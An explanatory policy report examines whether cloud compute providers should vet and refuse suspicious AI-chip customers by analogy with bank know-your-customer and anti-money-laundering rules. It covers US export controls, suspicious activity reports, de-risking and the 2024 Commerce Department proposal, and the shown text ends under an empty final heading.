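# Compute providers as gatekeepers: refusing cloud computing to customers who raise red flags

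## Compute providers and the proposal that they refuse suspicious customers

A compute provider is a company that gives others access to large-scale computing, usually by renting out AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI systems. Few developers can afford their own data centres, so a great deal of AI work runs on these companies' hardware. Since 2023, a number of researchers and some companies, including Microsoft, have argued that providers should vet customers roughly as banks do, by finding out who they are, watching for warning signs, and refusing or ending service when a suspicion is not resolved. The US government has since written part of that idea into its export rules.

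Suppose a four-month-old company asks to rent 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from a cloud provider for ninety days and says they are for "research". Its only shareholder is a holding company in a jurisdiction that does not make ownership records public, and its representative does not reply when the provider asks who ultimately owns it. The provider has no evidence of wrongdoing. The company could be a start-up whose investors value their privacy, or a front for a Chinese firm to which no one may sell such chips without a US licence. What is the provider allowed to do, what is it required to do, and what should it do?

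### What a compute provider sells

The basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing over a network and runs whatever software it likes. A chatbot subscriber, by contrast, gets a finished model and has little control over the machines that run it. For AI work, the machines come in clusters, groups of linked computers that each hold several AI chips and can work together on a single job. Some of this capacity is on demand, meaning the customer pays by the hour and can leave at any time. For larger amounts, customers usually reserve a fixed number of chips for months or years. An on-demand customer with a credit card may be at work within minutes, but a customer who wants 4,000 chips for three months normally has to negotiate a contract, which gives the provider a natural occasion to ask questions.

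The largest compute providers, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle, with Alibaba and Tencent in China. These six run general-purpose clouds, and AI is one of their several lines of business. Specialised GPU clouds such as CoreWeave rent out little except AI chips, often to a small number of large customers. (GPUs are graphics processors, from which most AI chips descend.) Resellers own few or no chips and rent out capacity they get from other companies, so the data centre's operator may know the reseller well but know nothing about the actual user.

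In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Tang (2026) reported that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China in breach of US export controls.

Hyperscalers pose a different problem because several leading AI developers are hyperscalers or work closely with one. When *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described the market, OpenAI worked closely with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Such a provider would have to police itself or a valued partner, which is a weaker check than oversight by an unrelated company. The paper therefore counts firms such as Meta as compute providers, even though they keep most of their computing for themselves. Otherwise, an AI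 company could escape oversight by claiming that it was nobody's customer. Its definition excludes services that offer only a ready-made model.

Developers rent computing mainly because of cost. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing used in training had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, much faster than hardware prices had fallen. A large training run has also generally needed its chips in one place, with enough power, cooling and network connections to support them. A company that spreads the cost of chips and facilities over many customers can rent out computing for less than most developers would pay to supply their own.

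### Why a provider can withhold computing

An AI system needs data, algorithms and computing, and only the computing is hard to copy. Once a dataset or training method leaks, it spreads easily and nobody can take it back. Heim and colleagues write that computing hardware is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and add that a small number of firms dominate its supply chain.

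Large clusters are detectable mostly because of their size. Tens of thousands of chips fill large buildings and draw power on an industrial scale. Compute is excludable because whoever controls a chip can keep others from using it. An hour of chip time that goes to one customer is not available to another, and the operator can revoke a login. Compute is also quantifiable because chip-hours can be counted. The applicant's order comes to 8.64 million chip-hours, which the provider has to calculate anyway for billing, and Egan and Heim point out that chip-hours can be converted into a total number of operations.

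Market concentration is a weaker argument for the proposal. Heim and colleagues observe that far fewer companies can provide computing for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, than there are banks. That is most plausible for the very largest orders. An order for 4,000 chips is small by the standards of 2026, and many more firms could fill it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of American AI chips after the US tightened its controls on exports to China, as data centres were built in those countries to serve Chinese demand. A customer whom one provider turns away may well find another, and perhaps lose only some time and money.

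A provider that rents out computing keeps more control over it than a company that sells chips. Egan and Heim make this comparison in discussing export controls. Once a chip has left the country, the exporting state can't recall it or control its use, and a buyer can combine chips from many small purchases into one large cluster. Rented computing is supplied only as it is used, and the provider can restrict it or shut it off at any stage. They concluded, though not everyone in Washington agreed, that the US should let Chinese companies keep renting, with monitoring and targeted limits, because a blanket ban would make American firms lose market share while China built up its own capacity.

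But cutting off a customer only prevents further use of the chips. If the applicant trains a model for eighty days and copies the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to its own storage, switching off the chips on day eighty-one won't get them back. Refusing the customer at the outset, or cutting it off early, is therefore much more effective than acting late. This pushes the provider to decide when it knows least about the customer.

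### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues describe four roles in which a provider could support AI regulation. As a securer, it protects its customers' models and data against theft, with measures ranging from locks and guards to firewalls. As a record keeper, it stores information on who its customers are and how much computing they use, much of which it already holds for billing. As a verifier, it checks, for instance, whether customers are who they claim to be or whether the jobs they run match the jobs they declared. As an enforcer, it restricts or ends access for customers who break the rules.

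Refusing service is a form of enforcement, and it can be partial. A provider can withhold chips until a developer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run. It can also stop a single job, slow a job down, or reduce the number of chips it supplies. If a workload raises a red flag, meaning a fact about a customer or its activity that calls for inquiry before the provider serves the customer further, the provider can limit the workload while it investigates.

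In a 2024 assessment of what providers could do, Heim and colleagues rated closing accounts as highly feasible and noted that providers do it widely. They thought providers could likely verify customers' identities, given a rigorous enough process, and could likely detect large training jobs and large-scale inference (running a model after training). They judged that providers could not check what data a customer trains on, or block a particular model, without looking directly at the customer's code or data.

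So a provider can easily cut off a customer, but its grounds for doing so have to come largely from records and verification. From those it can learn a fair amount about who the customer is and how much computing it uses, but rather little about the purpose. Our applicant's "research" could be almost anything that runs on 4,000 chips. Sometimes the grounds will come from elsewhere, such as a tip from a law enforcement agency, which is one reason Heim and colleagues want to keep verification and enforcement distinct. Another is that a provider that finds a violation may be able to respond with something milder than a cut-off.

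### From a suggestion to a binding rule

The US government took an interest in cloud companies' customers before they became a topic in the AI debate. An executive order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers would verify the identity of their foreign customers, in order to counter malicious hacking. In 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for making AI development more accountable through techniques modelled on "know your customer" (KYC), the duty of banks to establish and verify who their customers are.

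Egan and Heim developed the suggestion into a scheme that October. They noted that US cloud providers then had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI computing. Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of total operations, to avoid affecting ordinary customers. Above it, providers would keep records, look out for fraud and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. The government could also require them to deny access to "entities of concern". Under this scheme, the government decides which customers to exclude. Having providers refuse customers on their own judgement would go a step further.

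President Biden's executive order on AI, also issued in October 2023, called for identity checks on foreign customers and for reports when such customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule with these requirements in 2024. Binding limits on whom a provider may serve came from export controls instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had earlier advised that supplying computational capacity was a service outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS reversed this position in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres outside the US to have a licence to supply large amounts of computing from advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or whose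 ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under US arms embargo, including China.

The 2026 rule addresses a narrower concern than the proposals did. Egan and Heim also wanted to close the gap in export controls, but they worried about dangerous models regardless of who trained them. The rule depends mainly on where the customer's parent company is based, so it does not cover a domestic company with alarming plans. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

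### Three grounds for refusing

A provider can cut off a customer for very different reasons, which are easy to confuse. To the customer, every cut-off looks the same, because the login stops working.

One reason a provider might refuse a customer is that the law forbids the service, either outright or without a licence that the customer or provider lacks. In that case, the provider has no discretion once the facts are clear.

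A breach of the provider's own terms is a matter of contract. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers write conditions on safe AI development into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a regulator. This applies only to customers who have agreed to the terms and violated them. A provider that turns away an applicant who has signed nothing relies instead on a business's ordinary freedom to choose its customers, within the limits of discrimination and competition law.

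A provider may also have only a suspicion, as with the applicant for 4,000 chips. Nobody has shown that the applicant has broken a law or a contract, and its hidden owner and vague purpose are as consistent with an innocent explanation as with a guilty one. A provider that refuses customers on such evidence must accept that it will sometimes refuse honest ones.

A provider's grounds for refusing a customer over the same fact can change as it learns more. An undisclosed owner is at first only suspicious. If the applicant signs a contract that requires true information about ownership, and lies, it has breached the contract. If the owner turns out to be a company in Shenzhen and the chips are in Malaysia, the provider may be prohibited from serving the applicant.

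US export law now requires providers to act on a prohibition of that kind, but enforcing their own terms remains their choice, and no general rule requires them to refuse a customer on suspicion alone. Chip suppliers have the closest thing to a duty to act on suspicion. The National Law Review explains that if an overseas data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to have "knowledge" of a forbidden use and must resolve the doubt before proceeding.

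The rule's effect on the applicant therefore depends largely on where the chips are. The order is more than five times the rule's threshold, which the National Law Review puts at about 758 H100s. If the data centre is in Malaysia and the hidden owner is Chinese, the provider needs a licence. The provider would also be unwise not to press the applicant about its ownership, since "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability. If the same chips are in Virginia, nobody has exported them and the rule by its terms does not apply. As far as this rule is concerned, the provider may then accept or refuse the applicant.

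## How banks handle suspicious customers

Banks have dealt for decades with customers who have hidden owners and vague purposes, and Egan and Heim drew on that experience for their scheme. In the US, the main law is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has amended many times, most heavily through the Patriot Act of 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, writes most of the detailed rules. The rules target terrorist financing and money laundering, which means passing off the proceeds of crime as legitimate money.

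Suppose the applicant for 4,000 chips, a Delaware company, first needs a bank account to pay for them. Its representative tells the bank more than he tells the compute provider, naming a private investor as the sole owner of the holding company.

### Identity and ownership

Banks' duty to identify new customers comes from Section 326 of the Patriot Act. Under the regulation, which eCFR's *Subpart B—Programs* reproduces, a bank must obtain a company's name, address and taxpayer number before opening an account for it. The bank may verify these details afterwards, within a "reasonable time", by using documents such as certified articles of incorporation or by comparing the details with a public database. It must also check the company against any terrorist lists that the Treasury designates for the purpose, and keep the identifying information until five years after the account closes.

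The bank needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It must have written procedures for when it can't form one, covering when to decline the account, how far the customer may use it while the bank is still checking their identity, when to close it, and when to file a report. The regulation leaves the content of those procedures largely to the bank.

The bank also has to find out who is behind the company. The customer due diligence rule, in force since 2018 and explained in FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), counts two kinds of people as beneficial owners: any individual who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company, and a single individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. Indirect stakes are added together. In FinCEN's example, Betty owns 20% of the customer through one company and 16⅔% through another,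 so she counts as an owner with 36⅔%. Two other investors with 16⅔% each do not count. Similarly, if five people each held a fifth of our applicant, the bank would need to record only the name of one senior manager.

The weak point is that the bank learns all this by asking the representative, and it may rely on his answer unless it knows of facts that reasonably call the answer into question. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* notes that FinCEN distinguishes between verifying who a person is and establishing that the person really owns the company. The bank has to do only the first. It can confirm that the investor's passport is genuine and still have only the representative's word that the investor owns the holding company. A careful bank would probably ask for the share register, given where the holding company is, but the rule doesn't expressly require it to.

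Recent changes have mostly lightened these checks. Since February 2026, banks have not had to repeat the ownership check each time an existing customer opens another account, unless they learn of facts that cast doubt on the earlier answers or their own risk procedures require it. A proposal of November 2026 would make this permanent. According to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026), it would also stop banks from accepting one kind of taxpayer number as a beneficial owner's identification, and would expressly permit questions about immigration status where risk indicators warrant them. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

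A change to the government's own records matters more for our applicant. The Corporate Transparency Act had required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies, and it will delete what US persons had already submitted, according to Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026). The law firm warns that foreign owners could avoid reporting by forming a company in the United States. Our Delaware applicant would have nothing to report, so FinCEN's records can't be used to check what its representative says about who owns it.

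### From an unusual payment to a report

After opening an account, a bank must understand the "nature and purpose" of the customer relationship well enough to draw up a risk profile, and must keep monitoring the relationship. Banks commonly use the profile to rate the customer as low, medium or high risk. For high-risk customers, FinCEN suggests monitoring more closely or asking what activity to expect. A bank may also ask about people who own less than 25% of a business customer, though FinCEN accepts that this often wouldn't help.

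The bank uses the expected activity as a baseline for judging later payments. Suppose the applicant told the bank to expect a few large investments from its owner and regular payments to suppliers. In its third month, it receives $9 million from three trading companies it had not mentioned, and within a day it sends nearly all of it to a data-centre operator. The bank's software, which compares payments with the customer's profile and with known patterns of laundering, raises an alert.

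An analyst has to sort the alerts, most of which have innocent explanations. The analyst can ask the customer what the payments were for. Under section 314(b) of the Patriot Act, banks that have notified FinCEN may share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, with protection from liability. If the trading companies bank in the US, the analyst can ask their bank about them, though the bank doesn't have to answer. Suppose the representative says the trading companies are early customers but never produces a contract.

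The bank now has to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to FinCEN. Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the transaction must involve at least $5,000, and the bank must know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" that it meets one of three conditions. The first is that the money comes from crime, and the second is that the customer arranged the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements. The third is that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts. The applicant's payments fit the third condition, so the bank doesn't have to suspect any particular crime.

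A bank has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report after it first detects the facts that may justify one. If it had no suspect at that point, it may take up to 30 more days to identify one. If the matter is urgent, such as laundering still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. It then keeps the report and supporting documents for five years and gives the supporting documents to the authorities on request.

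If the analyst accepts the explanation, the bank need not record why. According to official answers that the credit-union regulator NCUA (2025) published in October 2025, banks had previously been encouraged, but never required, to document such decisions. Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* nonetheless calls the change a reversal of longstanding guidance, which suggests that many banks had treated the encouragement as a requirement. The Treasury's stated purpose, in FinCEN (2025), was to move effort from "low-value activity" to the most significant threats. Without a note, however, it is harder to find out later whether an analyst weighed the evidence or simply cleared a backlog.

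### What happens to the account

A bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) does not have to close the account. The reporting regulation does not mention closure, and the identification rule mentions it only for customers whose identity the bank has failed to verify. The guidance on repeated reports is based on the assumption that many accounts will stay open. In the timetable that Norton Rose Fulbright reproduces, a bank detects suspicious activity on day 0 and files on day 30. It then reviews the 90 days after that filing, through day 120, and files again by day 150 if the activity has continued.

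Investigators sometimes want a suspicious customer's account kept open so they can keep monitoring it. Since 2007, FinCEN has advised that law enforcement agencies should make such requests in writing and that the final decision remains the bank's. The bank may therefore keep the account open and monitor it, restrict it, or close it. Many banks close accounts after filing several reports on the same customer, but they do so under their own policies and contracts.

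Whatever it decides, the bank may not tell the applicant about the report, a disclosure known as tipping off. The prohibition covers the SAR itself and any information that would reveal its existence. If the bank receives a subpoena for either, it must refuse and notify FinCEN, so a customer who sues over a closed account can't use the lawsuit to obtain the report.

Banks had often taken the ban on disclosing suspicious activity reports to mean that they should say as little as possible to customers. In their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (September 2026), FinCEN and four other federal agencies said that a bank may discuss with a customer the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions that concern it. It may also ask about the source of the money and tell the customer that it is closing the account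 over suspected fraud. It may do these things even if a reasonable person could guess from the conversation that the bank had filed a report. The law has never forbidden banks to disclose the facts behind a report.

The law also protects a bank that reports possible wrongdoing to the government, whether or not it had to report. The bank is not liable to anyone for the report or for failing to tell the customer about it, so it can safely report on thin evidence. But the regulation's protection applies to the disclosure and doesn't mention closing an account. If the bank wrongly closes a customer's account, it has to defend that decision under its contract and general law.

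These rules largely separate suspicion from punishment. The bank can act on a low standard of evidence because it only has to pass the matter to investigators, who can find out whether the trading companies are real. The customer may never notice the report, whereas closing the account on the same evidence would immediately hurt an honest customer.

### When the government names the target

Under Section 311 of the Patriot Act, the government, rather than the banks, decides whom banks must avoid, and the banks carry out the decision. The Treasury, acting through FinCEN, may find that a foreign jurisdiction, a foreign financial institution, a type of account or a class of transactions is "of primary money laundering concern". It can then impose "special measures". Most of these require US banks to keep extra records or collect extra information. The most severe forbids US banks to open or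 maintain correspondent accounts, or puts conditions on them. Foreign banks hold these accounts with US banks to make payments in dollars.

A proposal reproduced on regalert.today would impose the ban on MBaer, a Swiss bank. FinCEN alleges that the bank had inadequate controls and facilitated money laundering for Venezuelan corruption schemes and illicit Russian and Iranian activities. A proposal can be enough to make a bank fail, even without a final rule. In February 2018 FinCEN proposed a ban on ABLV, then one of Latvia's largest banks. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail.

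Special measures are harsher than anything a suspicious activity report (SAR) leads to directly, but the government has to publish its finding and reasons, and a court can review them. A US bank that ends a correspondent account under a special measure doesn't have to judge the foreign bank for itself.

Countries coordinate their rules through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its forty Recommendations, which cover customer due diligence, beneficial ownership, reporting and tipping off. The Recommendations are firmer about refusal than the US identification rule. Under them, a bank that cannot complete its due diligence should refuse to open the account or end the existing relationship, and should consider filing a report.

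The FATF's members assess one another's laws and results, and it publishes lists of the countries that fall short. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their shortcomings under increased monitoring. The FATF calls on members to apply extra scrutiny to countries on the "black list" and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures against them. It cannot fine anyone, and the lists work mainly because banks and investors read them. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

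The FATF has less influence over its most powerful members. In 2016 it rated the US non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership. It raised the rating in 2024, after Congress created a register of company owners, but the US has since exempted its own companies from that register.

### Results and costs

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) from all types of institution in the 2023 fiscal year. It is harder to say how many of them led to further investigation. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they reviewed around 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the SARs.

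That figure understates the reports' use, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. A 2020 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, drew on a survey of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. It estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used Bank Secrecy Act reports. Most investigators find the database useful, even though most individual reports in it never prompt anyone to contact the bank. Taken together, reports can also show a pattern that no single bank could see. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a FinCEN analysis of 33,904 reports that linked about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity to online investment scams. That total covers money that banks found suspicious, and much of it had presumably gone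 by the time they reported it.

Estimates of how much money is stopped are old, rough and low. In 2011, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that less than 1% of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system, and probably around 0.2%, was seized. Seizures are an incomplete measure, because some criminals may avoid banks that check their customers, and nobody has a good estimate of this deterrent effect.

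The 19 institutions in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent about $2.4 billion a year and employed more than 14,000 people on these duties and sanctions compliance. Small banks spend more relative to their size. Among eleven banks the GAO examined, compliance made up about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

Banks spend this money partly because failure can cost far more. In October 2024, TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit money laundering and to failing to maintain an adequate compliance programme. It agreed to pay about $3 billion to several authorities. The bank had most of the required controls on paper but had decided not to pay to run them properly. According to the Justice Department, its automated system had left 92% of its transaction volume, some $18.3 trillion,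 unmonitored for more than six years, and three laundering networks had moved over $670 million through its accounts. One of the networks had bribed staff with gift cards.

The authorities still punish such failures. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, in its second action against the firm. Morrison Foerster describe the penalty as FinCEN's largest against a securities broker under the Act. Smaller failings may soon matter less, because under an April 2026 proposal a bank with a properly designed programme would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out (FinCEN, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Other federal supervisors would have to give FinCEN's director 30 days' notice before a significant action, except in urgent cases. When weighing a case, the director would consider whether the bank had supplied highly useful information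 to law enforcement or national security officials.

The proposal was still under debate in October 2026, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported disagreement over whether it would improve supervision or just weaken it. There is a decent case for the change. A bank that can be faulted for any missed report but never for a useless one will file too many, and millions of defensive reports make the few important ones harder to find. But TD Bank's failure began with decisions to save money, and a bank that expects lenient supervision has more reason to make such decisions.

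### De-risking

A bank can also protect itself by dropping customers who generate alerts. De-risking means dropping whole classes of customers because checking them costs more than the bank earns from them. The FATF describes de-risking as avoiding risk instead of managing it, and has said since 2014 that its standards call for case-by-case decisions.

Banks often close the accounts of firms that send migrants' earnings home. These firms handle many small payments to poor countries, often in cash, and a bank that serves them doesn't know their customers. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, ordered Merchants Bank of California to improve its controls. The bank had been a main channel for transfers from the US to Somalia, and in February 2015 it closed the accounts of the Somali money-transfer firms. It could do so without finding that any particular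 firm was laundering money. Somalia had almost no formal banks at the time, and many families there lived on these transfers.

Charities that work in conflict zones have similar trouble. The Charity & Security Network, an association of non-profits, reported in 2017 that two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had difficulties with financial services, mostly delayed transfers and demands for more paperwork. Account closures were much less common. Banks have also dropped other banks. The Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. Small countries can lose much of their access to dollar payments as a result.

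Banks tend to blame regulation when they drop customers. They say that the revenue from a small remittance firm or charity is tiny compared with the possible fine, and that examiners criticise them for keeping risky customers but not for dropping honest ones. In its 2023 de-risking strategy, the Treasury instead named profitability as the main factor, alongside reputation, a bank's appetite for risk and unclear regulatory expectations. Both explanations fit the decline in correspondent banking, since banks were also cutting unprofitable business after the financial crisis.

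The two explanations overlap, because regulation largely determines how much due diligence a risky customer needs, and the cost of that work can make the customer unprofitable. But the Treasury's finding does rule out the idea that banks drop these customers mainly because they have found something wrong with them. For a large, lucrative customer, a bank can justify paying a team of analysts to investigate the same warning signs that would lead it to drop a small charity.

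US law has started to discourage this. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires FinCEN, when it sets standards for banks' programmes, to consider the goal of extending financial services to people who lack them. The April 2026 proposal would have banks focus more on higher-risk customers and less on lower-risk ones. It might spare ordinary customers some pointless questions, but a Somali remittance firm would probably still count as higher-risk, and its bank would still have to decide whether the firm's fees cover the cost of checking it.

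## Establishing who the customer is

The bank now has a file on the applicant for 4,000 chips, with a company name, a taxpayer number and a private investor listed as the owner. The compute provider has no access to that file, so it must find out for itself who is placing the order. If the chips are in Virginia, no US law specifies how it must do this.

### What a provider already holds

When the Commerce Department asked in 2021 what information providers collect from new customers, companies replied that they had no uniform set of data but normally required an email address and a means of payment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarises their answers.

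Providers learn more once a customer starts using their services. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and found that providers may hold legal names, identity documents, tax numbers and bank details. They may also record the user's IP address (which roughly locates the connection), time zone, device and language. Customers can fake much of this. A virtual private network can make a user in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, and a stolen credit card comes with a real person's name and billing address.

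A provider can measure how much compute a customer uses far more reliably than it can establish who the customer is. Heim and colleagues consider the chip-hours on the bill highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. The provider knows exactly how many chip-hours the applicant ordered, but it depends on a representative for the owner's name, and the representative has stopped answering.

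Contract talks for a large order give the provider a better chance to ask who the customer is. Egan and Heim suggest that providers may already run something like an identity check at that stage to make sure they get paid. But a credit check only establishes whether the customer can pay, and a front for a rich Chinese firm would probably pass it more easily than an honest start-up.

### From the company to its owner

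A provider that wants to know more could start with questions that Egan and Heim adapted from banking. It would ask the company for proof of incorporation, its registered address, tax number and articles of association, and the names of its directors and senior managers. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it would ask for a full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an identity document number. It would also ask what the computing is for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublets it to.

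Companies should have most of these answers ready, since their banks ask for much the same information. Checking the answers is harder. The provider can confirm with Delaware that the applicant exists, but the state's public records don't name the applicant's shareholders. To find out who owns the holding company, the provider needs that company's share register, the investor's passport, and some evidence that the investor isn't a nominee, meaning someone who lends their name to the real owner. All of this would have to come from people who have good reason to mislead the provider if the applicant is a front.

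Egan and Heim hoped that the federal register of company owners, which was due to open in January 2024, would make it harder to hide behind shell companies. FinCEN has since exempted US companies from it.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers borrow "enhanced due diligence" from banks, a stricter procedure that can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer or its owner. An investigator might ask how the investor got the money. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the applicant's order costs about $17 million, and a person who can put that much into a four-month-old company usually has some traceable business history. These inquiries are slow and expensive, so a provider can make them for only a few customers.

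Proposals differ on when the stricter checks should begin. Heim and colleagues would apply them to customers who want enough hardware to train a frontier model efficiently. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024 would have required more information about the people behind a company when the ordinary checks failed or left the provider in doubt. The applicant clearly meets the Commerce Department's test but may not meet the one from Heim and colleagues, because 4,000 H100s are no longer a frontier-sized cluster.

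Neither proposal specifies how often a provider should repeat its checks. Egan and Heim would have providers recheck a customer that buys more computing than its stated project needs, or whose usage no longer fits that project. The 2024 rule would have required customers to report new beneficial owners and providers to recheck the details periodically. A ninety-day contract might end before a periodic recheck, so the provider has to do most of its checking before the customer gets access.

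### A threshold for the largest customers

Egan and Heim would apply all this only to customers above a threshold of total operations. In October 2023 they suggested setting it at roughly the amount OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models would have reached. Two months later, Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023) supported the initial threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, 10²⁶ operations, which was high enough to exclude every existing model.

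The applicant would fall below that threshold. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Even if all 4,000 chips ran at full speed for ninety days, which never happens in practice, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the threshold. The result is different under the export rule of November 2026, which is based on how much computing power a customer can use at once, however short the rental.

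A customer may also start small and keep buying, so the provider would keep a running total of each customer's computing use, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would end access for any customer who reached the threshold without passing the check. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less computing than the threshold or far more.

Below the threshold, Heim and Egan mostly wanted providers to give the Commerce Department statistics every six months on how much computing customers in each region had contracted for. A sudden rise in small orders from China might mean that developers were "structuring", a banking term for breaking up a large transaction to stay under a reporting limit. To catch a customer who splits a project between providers, Heim and Egan proposed that providers share information about customers who come close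 to the threshold. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. This works only if the customer uses the same name with both. If it rents through two shell companies, the providers would have to trace the owners of each company correctly and match the owners' names instead.

Egan and Heim suggest factors the government could use to define the "high-risk" profile that would oblige a provider to report a customer. Some are fairly mechanical, such as being on a US sanctions list or the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Another is an unclear source of funds, which might lead the government to require the customer to explain itself or lose access. That would fit the applicant well if its order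 were large enough.

Other factors on the list are much cruder. A company would score as riskier if a senior manager currently held a post at a research institution in a "country of concern", or if large amounts of data flowed to or from such a country. Many honest AI companies would match one of these factors. A match does limited harm if it only leads to a confidential report that an official reads and files, but it would be a serious injustice for providers to refuse customers because of one.

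A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could spot-check customers and penalise providers. Egan and Heim thought the US should then bring in allies with many data centres, starting with European countries and Japan, and eventually help set up an international body like the FATF. If the US acted alone, customers who valued their privacy could rent elsewhere.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

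The Commerce Department was addressing a different problem, which was that foreign hackers rented American servers for attacks and switched to new ones before investigators could catch up. President Trump's Order 13984 of January 2021 told the department to write rules against this, and President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 added AI training and foreign resellers. The department's January 2024 proposed rule had no minimum size because a hacker may need only one cheap server. It covered even free trials, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

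Every US provider of infrastructure as a service would have needed a written "customer identification programme" for its foreign customers. It would have had to ask all its customers whether they were foreign. The law firm Akin (2024) noted that providers would have to identify the beneficial owners of American accounts too. An account would have been outside the rule only if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. The applicant, as a Delaware company, counts as a US person, but its provider would still have had to find out who owned the holding company before treating the account as outside the rule.

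The rule used the same standard as banks, a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity, and let providers choose their own documents and methods. It was stricter than the banking rule in one respect, because providers had to have procedures for verifying foreign customers before opening their accounts. Like banks, they also needed procedures for customers whose identity they could not verify. Each year, a provider would have had to tell the department how many foreign accounts it had still not verified and give a date for shutting off each one.

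The rule would also have required providers to report within 15 days when they knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large AI model with potential uses in hacking. The report would have given the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's precautions against theft of the model. Providers would also have had to watch for changes. In one of the rule's examples, a model does not qualify for reporting when the contract begins, but changes in its training give the provider reason to think that it will.

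These reports would not have stopped anyone from training a model. To keep a customer out, the department would have used "special measures", which closely resemble those the Treasury can take against foreign banks. It could have prohibited or put conditions on accounts for a named foreign person or for people in a foreign jurisdiction. It would first have needed reasonable grounds to find a pattern of malicious cyber activity, and would have had to issue an unclassified written determination. A measure would have lapsed after 365 days unless the department extended it.

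Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, so a customer with a ninety-day contract could have finished its work and left before the deadline. The delay is reasonable for a measure against a whole country, where thousands of ordinary businesses would need to move their data, but it makes the power nearly useless against a single suspicious customer.

### What became of the rule

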